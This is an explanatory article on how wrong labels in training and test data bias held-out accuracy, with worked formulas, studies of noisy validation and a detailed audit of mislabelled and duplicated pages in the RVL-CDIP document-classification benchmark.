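# How held-out test accuracy can mislead when a model has memorised wrong training labels, and how to detect it

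## Wrong labels, memorisation and what a test set measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "cat" or "dog". In supervised learning, developers collect examples, label each with its class, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its predictions match the labels. They then estimate how well the classifier will do on new inputs by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that they kept out of training. Labels are therefore used both to train the classifier and to decide which of its answers count as correct. Many datasets contain some wrong labels, so a classifier can learn a mistake and sometimes be marked correct for repeating it.

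### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually split labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The algorithm fits the model to the training set. Developers use the validation set to make decisions outside the algorithm, such as how large to make the model or when to stop training. Since they keep whichever version does best on the validation set, that version's validation score tends to be too good. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that the final estimate of performance has to come from a test set that is not used at any stage of learning.

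Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first train-test split to Woody Bledsoe. He took a 1959 collection of characters handwritten by 50 people, fitted a recogniser to the characters from 40 of them and tested it on those from the other ten. Ranking models by test score has since become the dominant methodology for evaluating them, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) summarises the practice as allowing any use of the training set and ranking models by their scores on the test set.

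Held-out testing assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, an assumption that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers. Generalisation then means doing well on further draws from that distribution. If the model had no contact with the test set, the share of test examples it gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new ones. The standard error for accuracy $a$ on $n$ examples is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which is 0.3 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples. Using one test set repeatedly weakens the guarantee, because developers start to build models around its results.

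The estimate also holds only for data from the same source. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image collections using the original procedures, every model scored substantially lower on the new images, though the models that did better on the old images still did better on the new ones. The original training digits for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again, so that the training and test sets would share a common source.

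A random split of this kind also gives the training and test sets the same kinds of labelling mistake, because the labels in both come from the same process. The statistical argument doesn't require the labels to be correct, since the distribution covers inputs paired with whatever labels the dataset gives them. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the proportion of wrong labels.

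### Where wrong labels come from

An example's true label is its correct answer, and its recorded label is the one in the dataset. The noise rate is the share of examples whose true and recorded labels differ.

In ImageNet, a collection of web photographs used to develop much of modern computer vision, labelling errors can enter at two stages. As Hardt and Recht recount in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, its creators gathered candidate images for each category by searching Flickr for the category's name. About 49,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, then judged whether each candidate belonged. The search can return images that don't match the category, and workers may not know enough to judge them correctly. For example, 118 of the 1,000 categories in the version most researchers use are dog breeds.

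*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement and divides an annotator's error into three components. The first comes from items that are hard for everybody, such as a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence. The second comes from an annotator's stable tendencies, which may be due to a lack of medical training, for example. The third comes from lapses, which anybody can have when tired or distracted. Only the lapses look much like random noise, because the first two components recur whenever a similar item or the same annotator comes up. The framework also allows for tasks, such as spotting hate speech, where annotators may reasonably differ and a single true label may not exist.

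Automatic labelling also adds errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test data of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. Datasets whose collection was more automated generally had more errors. These are minimum figures, because the crowd workers reviewed only flagged examples. When experts also checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, the estimate for that dataset rose from about 6% to nearly 20%, although more than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were images that fitted two classes at once.

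### Three kinds of error

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how it came about. Take 4,000 photographs, 1,000 each of cats, dogs, foxes and rabbits.

Suppose a software fault scrambles 9% of the labels. Ninety foxes get a wrong label, about 30 each of "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and the other animals are mislabelled in the same way. This is symmetric noise, in which an error is equally likely to replace the true label with any of the other classes, regardless of the input.

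Suppose instead that the annotators can recognise cats, dogs and rabbits but now and then press "dog" for a fox. They label ninety foxes "dog", and which ninety doesn't depend on how the pictures look. This is class-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error depends on the true class but not otherwise on the input. When all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, as here, it is called pair-flip noise.

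Now suppose the annotators record "dog" for every fox standing in snow, and 90 of the foxes are. These errors are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern in the inputs, so a model can learn to predict them on new examples. The counts of foxes by recorded label are the same as under the pair flips, with 910 under "fox" and 90 under "dog", so the difference is visible only in the photographs.

These two kinds of error affect a learner very differently. Under the pair flips, nine out of ten foxes of any description still carry the label "fox", so "fox" remains the best guess for all of them. Under the snow rule, every snowy fox in the training set is labelled "dog", so "dog" becomes the best guess for snowy foxes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) derives the noise rates at which the best guess becomes wrong.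 With $c$ classes and symmetric noise, an ideal classifier keeps finding the true class until the noise rate passes $(c-1)/c$, which is 75% for the four animals and 90% for ten classes. With pair flips, the limit can be as low as 50%. There is no such safe range for errors that depend on the input. In experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, the worst arrangement of these errors lowered accuracy significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

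Real label errors seem to tend towards the more harmful kinds. Northcutt and colleagues concluded from their human reviews that the errors in common benchmarks are primarily systematic. But they use "systematic" broadly, and some of the errors they count, such as a tiger labelled "cheetah", could be class-dependent noise in the stricter sense.

### Two accuracies, two targets

Write $h(x)$ for the model's prediction on input $x$, $y$ for the true label and $\tilde{y}$ for the recorded one. In substance the definitions are those of *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020):

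$$\text{clean accuracy} = P[h(x) = y], \qquad \text{noisy accuracy} = P[h(x) = \tilde{y}].$$

Clean accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true labels. Noisy accuracy is the share that match the recorded labels, some of which are wrong. An ordinary test set measures noisy accuracy, but people tend to read the result as clean accuracy.

The two figures measure accuracy against different targets. Oyen and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for cancer in biological measurements. Its users want to know whether a patient has cancer, but its training and test data contain doctors' diagnoses, some of them mistaken. A model that predicted every diagnosis correctly would score 100% on the test set and still miss the tumours that the doctors missed.

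If the dataset follows the snow rule, a classifier that labels every fox as a fox has a clean accuracy of 100% on foxes and a noisy accuracy of 91%. A classifier that labels the snowy foxes as dogs has a clean accuracy of 91% and a noisy accuracy of 100%, so anyone choosing by test score would pick it over the first.

Two models with equal clean accuracy can score very differently on noisy labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives an example of two three-class classifiers that both have a clean accuracy of 60%, but one scores 50% on the noisy labels and the other 38%. These scores follow if the recorded label is the right class 60% of the time, one wrong class 35% of the time and the other wrong class 5% of the time. When the first classifier errs, it picks the more common wrong class ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.50$), while the second picks the rarer one ($0.6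 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.38$). The first scores 12 points higher only because its errors match the wrong labels more often.

The two accuracies can also move in opposite directions. In the experiments of *TrustNet* (2020), accuracy on clean test labels fell almost linearly as the noise rate increased, while accuracy on noisy test labels fell and then rose. At high noise rates, the images under a label such as "automobile" were more often trucks than automobiles, and a model that had learned this mislabelling agreed more and more with the noisy test labels.

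### Networks that fit random labels

This matters because models can fit wrong labels, even random ones. Many researchers once expected a network with nothing to learn to struggle visibly in training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the pictures, and trained standard image networks with unchanged settings. One network, with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level for ten classes. With the original labels, the same network reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of over a million random labels from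 1,000 categories.

They also gave each training image a random class with probability $p$. (A random class is correct a tenth of the time, so the noise rate was $0.9p$.) The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every value of $p$, and test error rose steadily with $p$ until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate values of $p$, the networks learned the signal that remained in the labels and also fitted the wrong labels.

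Researchers now use "interpolation" to mean a perfect fit to the training data, in which the model reproduces every recorded label, including the wrong ones. (Hardt and Recht use the word in their textbook to mean doing well on more data from the same source.) Researchers still disagree about why interpolating models so often generalise well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects the popular explanation, a built-in preference for simple models, with generalisation.

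Training accuracy therefore stops being informative for evaluation, since a useful network and a useless one both reached 100%. The two were easy to distinguish by their test accuracy, but they are the extreme cases. With a modest share of wrong labels, a network can fit all of them and still do well on new images.

### Memorising an error and learning a pattern of errors

One way a network can reproduce a wrong training label is by memorising it as an exception. If one cat photograph is labelled "rabbit" because someone misclicked, the network can fit that label without changing how it classifies other cats. The random-label experiment shows this on a large scale, since memorising 50,000 labels did not help the network classify new pictures.

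Memorised errors can still make a model less accurate on new examples. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) claims that a network trained on noisy labels makes errors on new examples about as often as the training labels contained them, and between the same classes. If so, a network that had fitted the random pair flips would call an arbitrary 90 or so of 1,000 new foxes dogs. Test labels with the same kind of noise would also be wrong for about 90 arbitrary foxes, but the two groups would share only about eight animals, so the test would count few of the network's mistakes as correct. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, showed that when an input appears $l$ times among $n$ training examples, memorising its noisy labels adds error on the order of $l^2/n^2$ times the noise rate at that input. The added error is therefore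 small for a picture that appears once and much larger for a common kind of picture.

A network trained under the snow rule learns an incorrect pattern that generalises. It will classify a fox in snow as a dog even if that picture was not in its training set, and the test label will also be "dog".

There is evidence of this in real benchmarks. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 trained models on the 1,428 ImageNet test images for which reviewers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. No model had trained on these images, so NASNet cannot simply have memorised their labels. However, the comparison probably favours networks like ResNet-18, because the images came from a search that relied on the predictions of ResNet-50, a close relative. It is also unclear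 from the study whether the large models learned the errors from the training data or whether developers selected for them by choosing designs on this same test data for years.

Held-out accuracy can thus mislead in two ways. First, if the test labels contain the same errors that the model has learned, the measured accuracy is higher than the true accuracy. (Independent random errors in the test labels usually make a good model look worse than it is.) Second, the average may be accurate without showing that the model has fitted wrong labels or where this does harm, whether in a rare class or in pictures that closely resemble a mislabelled one.

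## When wrong test labels raise or lower the score

The effect of a wrong test label depends on what the model predicts for that example. Where the recorded label is right, a prediction counts equally towards clean and noisy accuracy. Where it is wrong, a model that predicts the recorded label gains a point it doesn't deserve, and a model that predicts the true label loses a point it does deserve. Any other prediction is wrong by either standard and leaves the difference unchanged. So:

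$$P[h(x)=\tilde y]-P[h(x)=y]=P[h(x)=\tilde y,\ \tilde y\neq y]-P[h(x)=y,\ \tilde y\neq y].$$

Let $\eta$ be the share of test examples with wrong labels. Among these examples, let $u$ be the share for which the model predicts the wrong label given, and $v$ the share for which it predicts the true label. Measured accuracy minus accuracy against the true labels is then $\eta(u-v)$.

The score therefore overstates clean accuracy only if the model repeats the test set's wrong labels more often than it corrects them. With many classes, this can happen even if the model repeats fewer than half of them. For example, it might repeat 30%, correct 20% and predict something else for the rest.

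The difference also can't exceed $\eta$ in either direction. If a model scores 90% on a test set with 6% wrong labels, its clean accuracy is between 84% and 96%. The score and the noise rate alone can't narrow that range, because they don't determine $u$ and $v$.

### Random errors lower a good model's score

Suppose the test labels contain symmetric noise. Write $A$ for the model's clean accuracy and $c$ for the number of classes. The model is right with probability $A$, and the recorded label then agrees with it with probability $1-\eta$. When the model is wrong, the recorded label agrees with it only if the labelling error happens to land on the same wrong class, which has probability $\eta/(c-1)$. Together:

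$$\text{noisy accuracy}=A(1-\eta)+(1-A)\frac{\eta}{c-1}.$$

For a model with 90% clean accuracy, ten classes and 20% of test labels wrong, this gives a measured accuracy of $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2/9=0.722$. The test understates the model's accuracy by almost 18 points, because the model gives the true label for 90% of the wrongly labelled examples and matches the wrong label for only about 1%.

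Subtracting $A$ from the formula leaves $\eta(1-cA)/(c-1)$, which is negative whenever $A$ is above $1/c$. Symmetric noise therefore lowers the expected score of every model that does better than random guessing. This holds even if the model has memorised the training errors, as long as the test-label errors are independent of the training errors. If memorising the noise makes a network misclassify 20% of new examples, with its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes, its clean accuracy is 80% and its expected score is 64.4%.

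The formula is linear in $A$, and *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* tested it on MNIST digits with 36% symmetric noise. It recorded both accuracies after each epoch (one pass through the training data) for about 100 epochs, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

Anyone who knows the noise rate can therefore solve for $A$, but the estimate is less precise than one made with correct labels. In the example above, the noisy score on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of 0.45 points, which rises to 0.58 when the score is converted to clean accuracy. With correct labels, the standard error would be 0.30. Matching that precision would take about 3.7 times as many noisy examples.

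Under class-dependent noise, the effect on accuracy is calculated separately for each class, and random errors can raise a weak model's score. The score on foxes can rise only if the model predicts some wrong class for them more often than "fox". Suppose annotators label a random 20% of foxes "dog", and the model recognises 40% of foxes and calls the other 60% dogs. Its noisy accuracy on foxes is $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2=44\%$, four points too high. A model that recognises 90% of foxes and calls the rest dogs scores 74%, 16 points too low.

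### Systematic errors can raise the score

Now suppose that 100 of 1,000 test examples are wrongly labelled in a pattern that the model has learned. The model gets 855 (95%) of the 900 correctly labelled examples right. On the other 100, it gives the wrong label for 90 and the true label for 10. Its noisy accuracy is $(855+90)/1000=94.5\%$ and its clean accuracy is $(855+10)/1000=86.5\%$. The noisy score overstates clean accuracy by eight points, which equals $\eta(u-v)=0.1\times(0.9-0.1)$.

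A second model does equally well on the 900 but corrects 90 of the errors and repeats 10. Its clean accuracy is 94.5% and its score is 86.5%, the reverse of the first model's figures. As with the foxes in snow, the worse model gets the higher score.

The effects of random and systematic errors on the score can also cancel out. Suppose that half of the 100 errors are systematic, as before, and the other half are symmetric noise over ten classes, and that the model is right on 95% of the examples with random errors. Its score is then 90.0% and its clean accuracy 90.8%. The score is nearly correct, although the model repeats 90% of the systematic errors.

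### Whether the highest score still picks the best model

Developers often only need to know which of several models is best, and a biased score can still rank them correctly. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* examines when this happens, and bases much of its analysis on what it calls class-preserving noise. Noise is class-preserving if, for every input, the most likely recorded label is the same as the most likely true label. The random pair flips in the fox example meet this condition, but the snow rule does not, even though it mislabels only 9% of foxes.

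The condition must hold for each kind of input separately, so a low overall noise rate doesn't guarantee it. The recorded labels alone aren't enough to verify it either, because a dataset in which every snowy fox is mislabelled "dog" can look the same as a correct dataset in which those animals are dogs. Telling the two apart requires outside information about the true labels.

The paper proves five facts about picking the model with the highest noisy accuracy from a given set, assuming a test or validation set large enough to measure that accuracy exactly:

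1. Under symmetric noise below the limit of $(c-1)/c$, the model with the highest noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy, whatever the models and the data. This follows from the straight line above, which slopes upwards below that limit.
2. No other kind of noise gives this guarantee for all models and all data.
3. Under any class-preserving noise, if the set contains the best possible classifier, that classifier also has the highest noisy accuracy.
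4. Suppose errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes but are more frequent for some inputs than for others. If the noise is class-preserving, the ranking still holds when no model's accuracy is correlated with the noise rate across inputs.
5. Under class-preserving noise that depends only on the true class, there is an upper limit on how much clean accuracy the choice can lose.

The proof that only symmetric noise gives the full guarantee uses data concentrated on a single input. If two classes are equally likely to be the true label there, they must also be equally likely to be the recorded label, or one of two equally good answers would score higher on the test. When one class is certain to be the true label, the others all have probability zero, so the labelling errors must be spread evenly over them. When all classes are equally likely to be the true label, they must also be equally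 likely to be the recorded label, so every class must have the same noise rate. A further step shows that the rate must also be the same for every input.

A model's test score depends partly on whether its errors fall on the inputs with the noisiest labels. Suppose that half of the inputs in a ten-class problem have no label errors and the other half have 40% symmetric noise. One model is right on 95% of the clean half and 85% of the noisy half, and another has these figures reversed. Both have a clean accuracy of 90%, but against the given test labels the first scores 73.3% and the second 71.1%. Real models might well resemble the first, if the pictures that annotators find hard are also hard for models.

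The limit on the lost accuracy can be very loose. It assumes that each input has only one possible true label and that the error probabilities follow the same pattern in every class. With 40% pair-flip noise and a best noisy accuracy of 50%, the chosen model could be up to 33 points less accurate than the best available. The limit shrinks to zero as the best noisy accuracy approaches $1-\eta$, here 60%.

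*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* proves a related theorem under narrower assumptions. The noise must be class-dependent, examples of each class must be labelled correctly more often than they are given any other single label, and a perfect classifier must be among the candidates. Under these conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, $1-\eta$, and any classifier whose noisy accuracy approaches that maximum also approaches 100% clean accuracy. A classifier's noisy accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the probabilities that an example of that class is given each label. The correct label has the largest probability, so the average is highest when the classifier always predicts the true class.

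Accuracy on noisy test labels tracks clean accuracy more closely when the probability of keeping the right label is much higher than that of the most common wrong one. The clean error rate is at most the shortfall from $1-\eta$ divided by the smallest gap between these two probabilities for any class. With 40% pair flips, the gap is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so each point below the 60% maximum can mean up to five points of clean error. A classifier that scores 55% might therefore have a clean accuracy of only 75%.

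The paper also gives a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 noisy validation examples, there is at most a 1% chance that a classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true noisy accuracy by more than 4.8 points. This margin applies to one classifier fixed in advance. Under 40% pair flips, a 4.8-point difference in noisy accuracy can correspond to 24 points of clean error.

The maximum of $1-\eta$ holds even if none of the candidate classifiers is perfect, so it is useful as a check. In the systematic example above, the noise rate was 10% and the score was 94.5%, which is above the 90% maximum for class-dependent noise of this kind. If a model scores clearly above $1-\eta$ on a large test set, either the estimate of the noise rate is too high or the model is predicting some of the wrong labels. But a score below $1-\eta$ doesn't rule out systematic errors, because the model's ordinary mistakes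 can offset the points it gains by matching wrong labels.

### Choosing by noisy validation in practice

These results give little reason to expect noisy validation to work well outside symmetric noise, since a set of trained networks will rarely include the best possible classifier. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* tested noisy validation in early stopping, which means ending training when validation accuracy stops improving and keeping the best version so far. The experiments covered ten noisy datasets and six loss functions (formulas for the error that training minimises), with three runs of each combination. They compared early stopping using validation labels with the same noise as the training labels against early stopping using clean ones.

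In 93% of the settings, the noisy version's final clean test accuracy was higher than the clean version's, or their uncertainty intervals overlapped. These settings included class-dependent and input-dependent noise, and the difference was usually within about one percentage point.

The criterion is lenient, however. On a set of handwritten characters with input-dependent noise, one loss function averaged 54% accuracy with noisy validation and 75% with clean validation, yet still met the criterion because the noisy results varied by 28 points. Noisy validation can also match clean validation without finding the best model. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, training to the end gave a higher average accuracy than early stopping with either noisy or clean validation, under all six loss functions.

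Noisy validation failed badly for decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. The task was to choose a tree's depth, the number of levels of questions, using 2,000 artificial examples in three classes with 42% pair-flip noise. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. For a neural network trained on the same data, clean and noisy accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

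The paper offers a partial explanation for the networks' success. It groups a network's wrong predictions by how often the noise produces each wrong label. If all these kinds of mistake become rarer until some epoch and more common afterwards, clean accuracy peaks at that epoch, and so does noisy accuracy if the noise is class-preserving. With such noise, the epoch with the highest noisy accuracy can be the wrong choice only if one kind of mistake becomes more common while another becomes rarer. In a test on three MNIST digits, where the noise turned each digit into one wrong digit 30% of the time and the other 15% of the time, the two kinds of mistake were rarest at epochs 5 and 6. A test with five CIFAR classes gave a similar result. Two small experiments don't establish that networks generally behave this way, and a series of ever deeper trees may not.

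In these experiments, clean and noisy validation began to give different accuracies where the class-preserving condition failed. In one version of MNIST, the noise relabelled some digits as each of two others with probability $\eta$, so they kept their own label with probability $1-2\eta$. The three probabilities are equal at $\eta=1/3$. Clean and noisy validation led to nearly the same accuracy below that rate and diverged as soon as the noise exceeded it. The same divergence appeared at 90% symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes.

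Evidence from naturally occurring errors is more limited. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* used Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, and chose the best epoch using either 14,000 clean or 14,000 noisy validation examples. Ordinary training reached 69.0% accuracy on a clean test set when the epoch was chosen with clean examples, and 69.1% when it was chosen with noisy ones. But the final epoch reached about 68% without any selection, so a poor choice of epoch would have lowered accuracy only slightly.

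Later work on medical images found larger losses. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared test accuracy at the epoch chosen by noisy validation with the best test accuracy at any epoch. On images of colorectal tissue in nine classes with 50% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 93.0% at the chosen epoch, 93.8% at the best epoch and an average of only 52.3% over the last few epochs. They also created input-dependent noise by drawing wrong labels from another network's predictions, so the errors tended to be plausible confusions. When this noise affected half the labels, choosing the epoch by noisy validation lost 0.3 points for ordinary training but more than ten points for two of the methods designed to resist noise. Some of these images may be close to the class-preserving limit, since a single plausible wrong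 class can receive nearly as many labels as the right one. The losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison picks the best epoch by its test accuracy.

Holding out a validation set also leaves fewer examples for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric label noise. Test accuracy was 80.3% when they held out 5% of the data and 77.4% when they held out 30%, even though larger validation sets gave a more accurate ranking of the epochs. Test accuracy reached 81.6% with a stopping rule that needs no validation set and is based on how many training predictions change from one epoch to the next.

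### Why rankings change less than scores

If two models both predict the true label for a mislabelled example in a shared test set, both lose a point, and the difference between their scores stays the same. In the symmetric example, models with clean accuracies of 90% and 88% score 72.2% and 70.7%. Each loses more than 17 points, but the difference between them shrinks by less than half a point.

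The identity shows what it takes to reverse a ranking. For models 1 and 2,

$$\text{noisy}_1-\text{noisy}_2=(\text{clean}_1-\text{clean}_2)+\eta\,[(u_1-v_1)-(u_2-v_2)].$$

Wrong test labels reverse the order of two models only if the worse model's $u-v$ exceeds the better model's by more than their difference in clean accuracy divided by $\eta$. With 5% wrong labels and a two-point difference in clean accuracy, the worse model's $u-v$ must be more than 40 percentage points higher. Since $u-v$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, wrong labels cannot reverse a difference in clean accuracy larger than $2\eta$.

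Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of wrong test labels in *BigO(Bench)*. In their benchmark, language models predict how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. An automatic procedure produces the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample for time and 82% for memory. The researchers replaced about 15% of the time labels with random ones and rescored ten models. Every score fell by between 13.7% and 14.3% of its value, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

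They also estimated that the difference between two models' scores would vary 1.8 to 3.0 times as much if each model were scored against its own set of wrong labels instead of a shared set. Comparing a benchmark's label error rate directly with the gap between two models' scores therefore exaggerates the risk that wrong labels change the models' ranking.

Shifting memory labels one step towards slower growth in memory use, for example from "grows in proportion to the input" to "constant", changed the ranking more, with nine of 66 model pairs switching order. Llama 4 Scout gained 5%, while the other eleven models lost between 0.4% and 6.7%. Nearly 60% of Llama 4 Scout's original mistakes had been exactly one step too low, the highest share of any model, so the shifted labels often matched its wrong answers.

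Chambon and colleagues chose which labels to corrupt at random, so their simulation doesn't cover errors that follow a pattern in the programs. They also point out that none of the models had trained on labels from their automatic procedure, so none could have learned its systematic mistakes. Models trained on labels from the same source as the test labels can learn that source's systematic mistakes, and those that learn them more thoroughly gain more in test score. This may have happened with the large networks on ImageNet.

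## Errors and duplicates shared by training and test data

A model's wrong answer on a held-out example can be marked correct for two reasons. The labelling process may make the same kind of mistake in both the training set and the test set. Or the test example may also occur in the training set with the same wrong label, in which case the error needn't follow any pattern. For example, if somebody uploads one picture of a fox twice and both copies are labelled "rabbit", a network that has memorised the training copy will answer "rabbit" for the test copy.

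Duplicates with correct labels also inflate test scores. A model that recalls the training copy gives the true answer, so its noisy and clean accuracy on the test set both rise above its accuracy on new examples. Only duplicates with wrong labels raise noisy accuracy relative to clean accuracy.

Copied errors raise the test score relative to clean accuracy and random errors lower it, so copied errors must be common before the score exceeds clean accuracy. For example, a ten-class test set might have 10% wrong labels, some copied from training and the rest symmetric noise, and a model might repeat every copied error and predict the true class for 90% of the other examples. If 35% of the wrong labels are copies, the model's score is still 2.3 points below its clean accuracy. The two are equal when the proportion is about 47%.

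### An audit of 400,000 scanned pages

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Researchers use it to test programs that sort documents into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés. Its creators published no definitions of the types, and the labels probably came from library staff who indexed the archive.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked every label. They wrote criteria for each type, starting from a sample of 16,000 pages. Seven undergraduates then spent about two years going through the collection in batches of 1,000 pages with the same recorded label, marking each page "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

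About 10.5% of the labels were faulty. Some 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the 16 types, 3.8% belonged to a different type, and 1.5% fitted the recorded type and at least one other. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

Many of the errors are systematic. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another type, 3,253 (83.9%) were memos. Of the 2,129 "invoices" they moved, 86.7% were budgets. The same mistakes occur in the training, validation and test pages, so a model can learn them in training and be marked correct for repeating them on the test pages.

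For example, the archive contains placeholder pages saying that an image is not available online, and most of them are labelled "advertisement". The test set has 54 of these pages, and the reviewers decided that none of them belongs to any type. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the recorded labels classified all 54 as advertisements, which matched the recorded label for 43 of the pages.

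The 10.5% estimate depends on Larson and Leach's own criteria, and another team might distinguish letters from memos differently. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between reviewers was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true rate is more likely higher than lower, because the lead rechecked all the suspected errors but only some of the labels the students accepted.

### How many wrong labels the models reproduced

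LayoutLLM has the highest published accuracy on RVL-CDIP, at 98.8%. The test set has 40,000 pages, so the model's predictions differed from the recorded label on 480 of them. The audit found 4,317 faulty labels in the test set. Even if all 480 differences were on pages with faulty labels, the model must have reproduced at least $4{,}317-480=3{,}837$ of the faulty labels, or 89%.

The reviewers could assign a different type to only 1,166 of these pages. By the same reasoning, LayoutLLM reproduced the wrong label on at least $1{,}166-480=686$ of them (59%). If its disagreements with the test labels were spread evenly over the test set, it would have reproduced about 1,152 of the wrong labels.

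The two minimums differ because the other 3,151 faulty pages have no single right answer. On 2,511 of them, any answer is wrong because the page fits none of the types. The other 640 fit several types, including the recorded one, so reproducing the label is not a mistake. The smaller count is therefore the better guide to how often the model got credit for an error it could have avoided. Those 1,166 pages alone raise its score above its clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.9 points.

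LayoutLLM's developers have not released the trained classifier, so outsiders can't check which pages it got wrong. But Larson and Leach tested LayoutLMv3, which also uses a page's text, layout and image. After training on the recorded labels, it gave the old label for 75.8% of the 1,166 mislabelled pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. A much simpler linear classifier based on word frequencies gave the old label for 56.8% and the corrected one for 34.6%.

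These figures imply that the recorded labels overstate LayoutLMv3's accuracy by 1.9 points and the simple classifier's by 0.7 on the 36,446 test pages with one agreed type. The more accurate model gains more from the errors, as the large networks seem to have done on ImageNet. A linear classifier that combines word frequencies with image features rose from fifth of 15 trained models on the original test set to second on the corrected one, 0.2 points ahead of LayoutLMv3.

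Part of the credit came from a cue unrelated to document type. During the litigation, the parties stamped an identification code on nearly every page, and pages with neighbouring numbers often have the same recorded label. Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages and rescored the models. The accuracy of the image networks fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 pages that fitted no type, fitted several or remained uncertain, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The networks had apparently used the codes mainly to predict labels that the page's content did not support.

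### Test pages that recur in training

To find duplicates, Larson and Leach used an image model to select the ten training pages most similar to each test page. They then compared the text of each pair and matched small visual details. They counted two scans of the same page as duplicates, as well as two copies of one form with different entries, because the layout largely determines the document type. On 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, the method found 82.9% of the duplicates and made no false matches.

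By this count, the training set contains a copy or near-copy of 35.2% of the test pages. The figure is 35.4% for the validation set, so the duplicates are spread across the whole collection and a new random split would not remove them. They are most common among standardised documents, affecting 82% of specifications but only 2% of file folders.

Models trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the test pages without a detected duplicate. Most of the models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did about as well on these pages as on the full test set, so the pages were not inherently harder.

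Of the pages with faulty or uncertain labels, 28.1% had duplicates, compared with 36.1% of correctly labelled pages. But the rate was 48.4% among the 1,166 pages that the reviewers moved to another type. Larson and Leach attribute this higher rate to the types involved, since forms and invoices are both often duplicated.

One can also calculate from the published accuracies that LayoutLMv3 gave the corrected label for roughly 23% of these pages without a duplicate and 8% of those with one. The simple text classifier did so for about 55% and 12%. This is what one would expect if models copy wrong labels from near-identical training pages. It isn't proof, because the two groups contain different mixtures of document types, and the figures don't show whether each training copy had the same wrong label.

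### Scores after the repairs

Larson and Leach also measured accuracy after repairing the benchmark, and most scores went up. The table gives their results in per cent for five models. ResNet-50 is an image network. Jev and CLIP are zero-shot models, which choose among the names of the types without training on RVL-CDIP. "Dropped" scores leave out the 4,719 faulty or uncertain pages. "Corrected" scores use new labels for 1,166 of those pages and leave out the other 3,553.

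| Model | Original | Dropped | Corrected | Corrected and retrained | All defects fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| Linear text classifier | 88.9 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 90.3 |
| Jev (page image) | 72.1 | 79.0 | 78.5 | – | – |
| CLIP | 43.7 | 46.8 | 46.6 | – | – |

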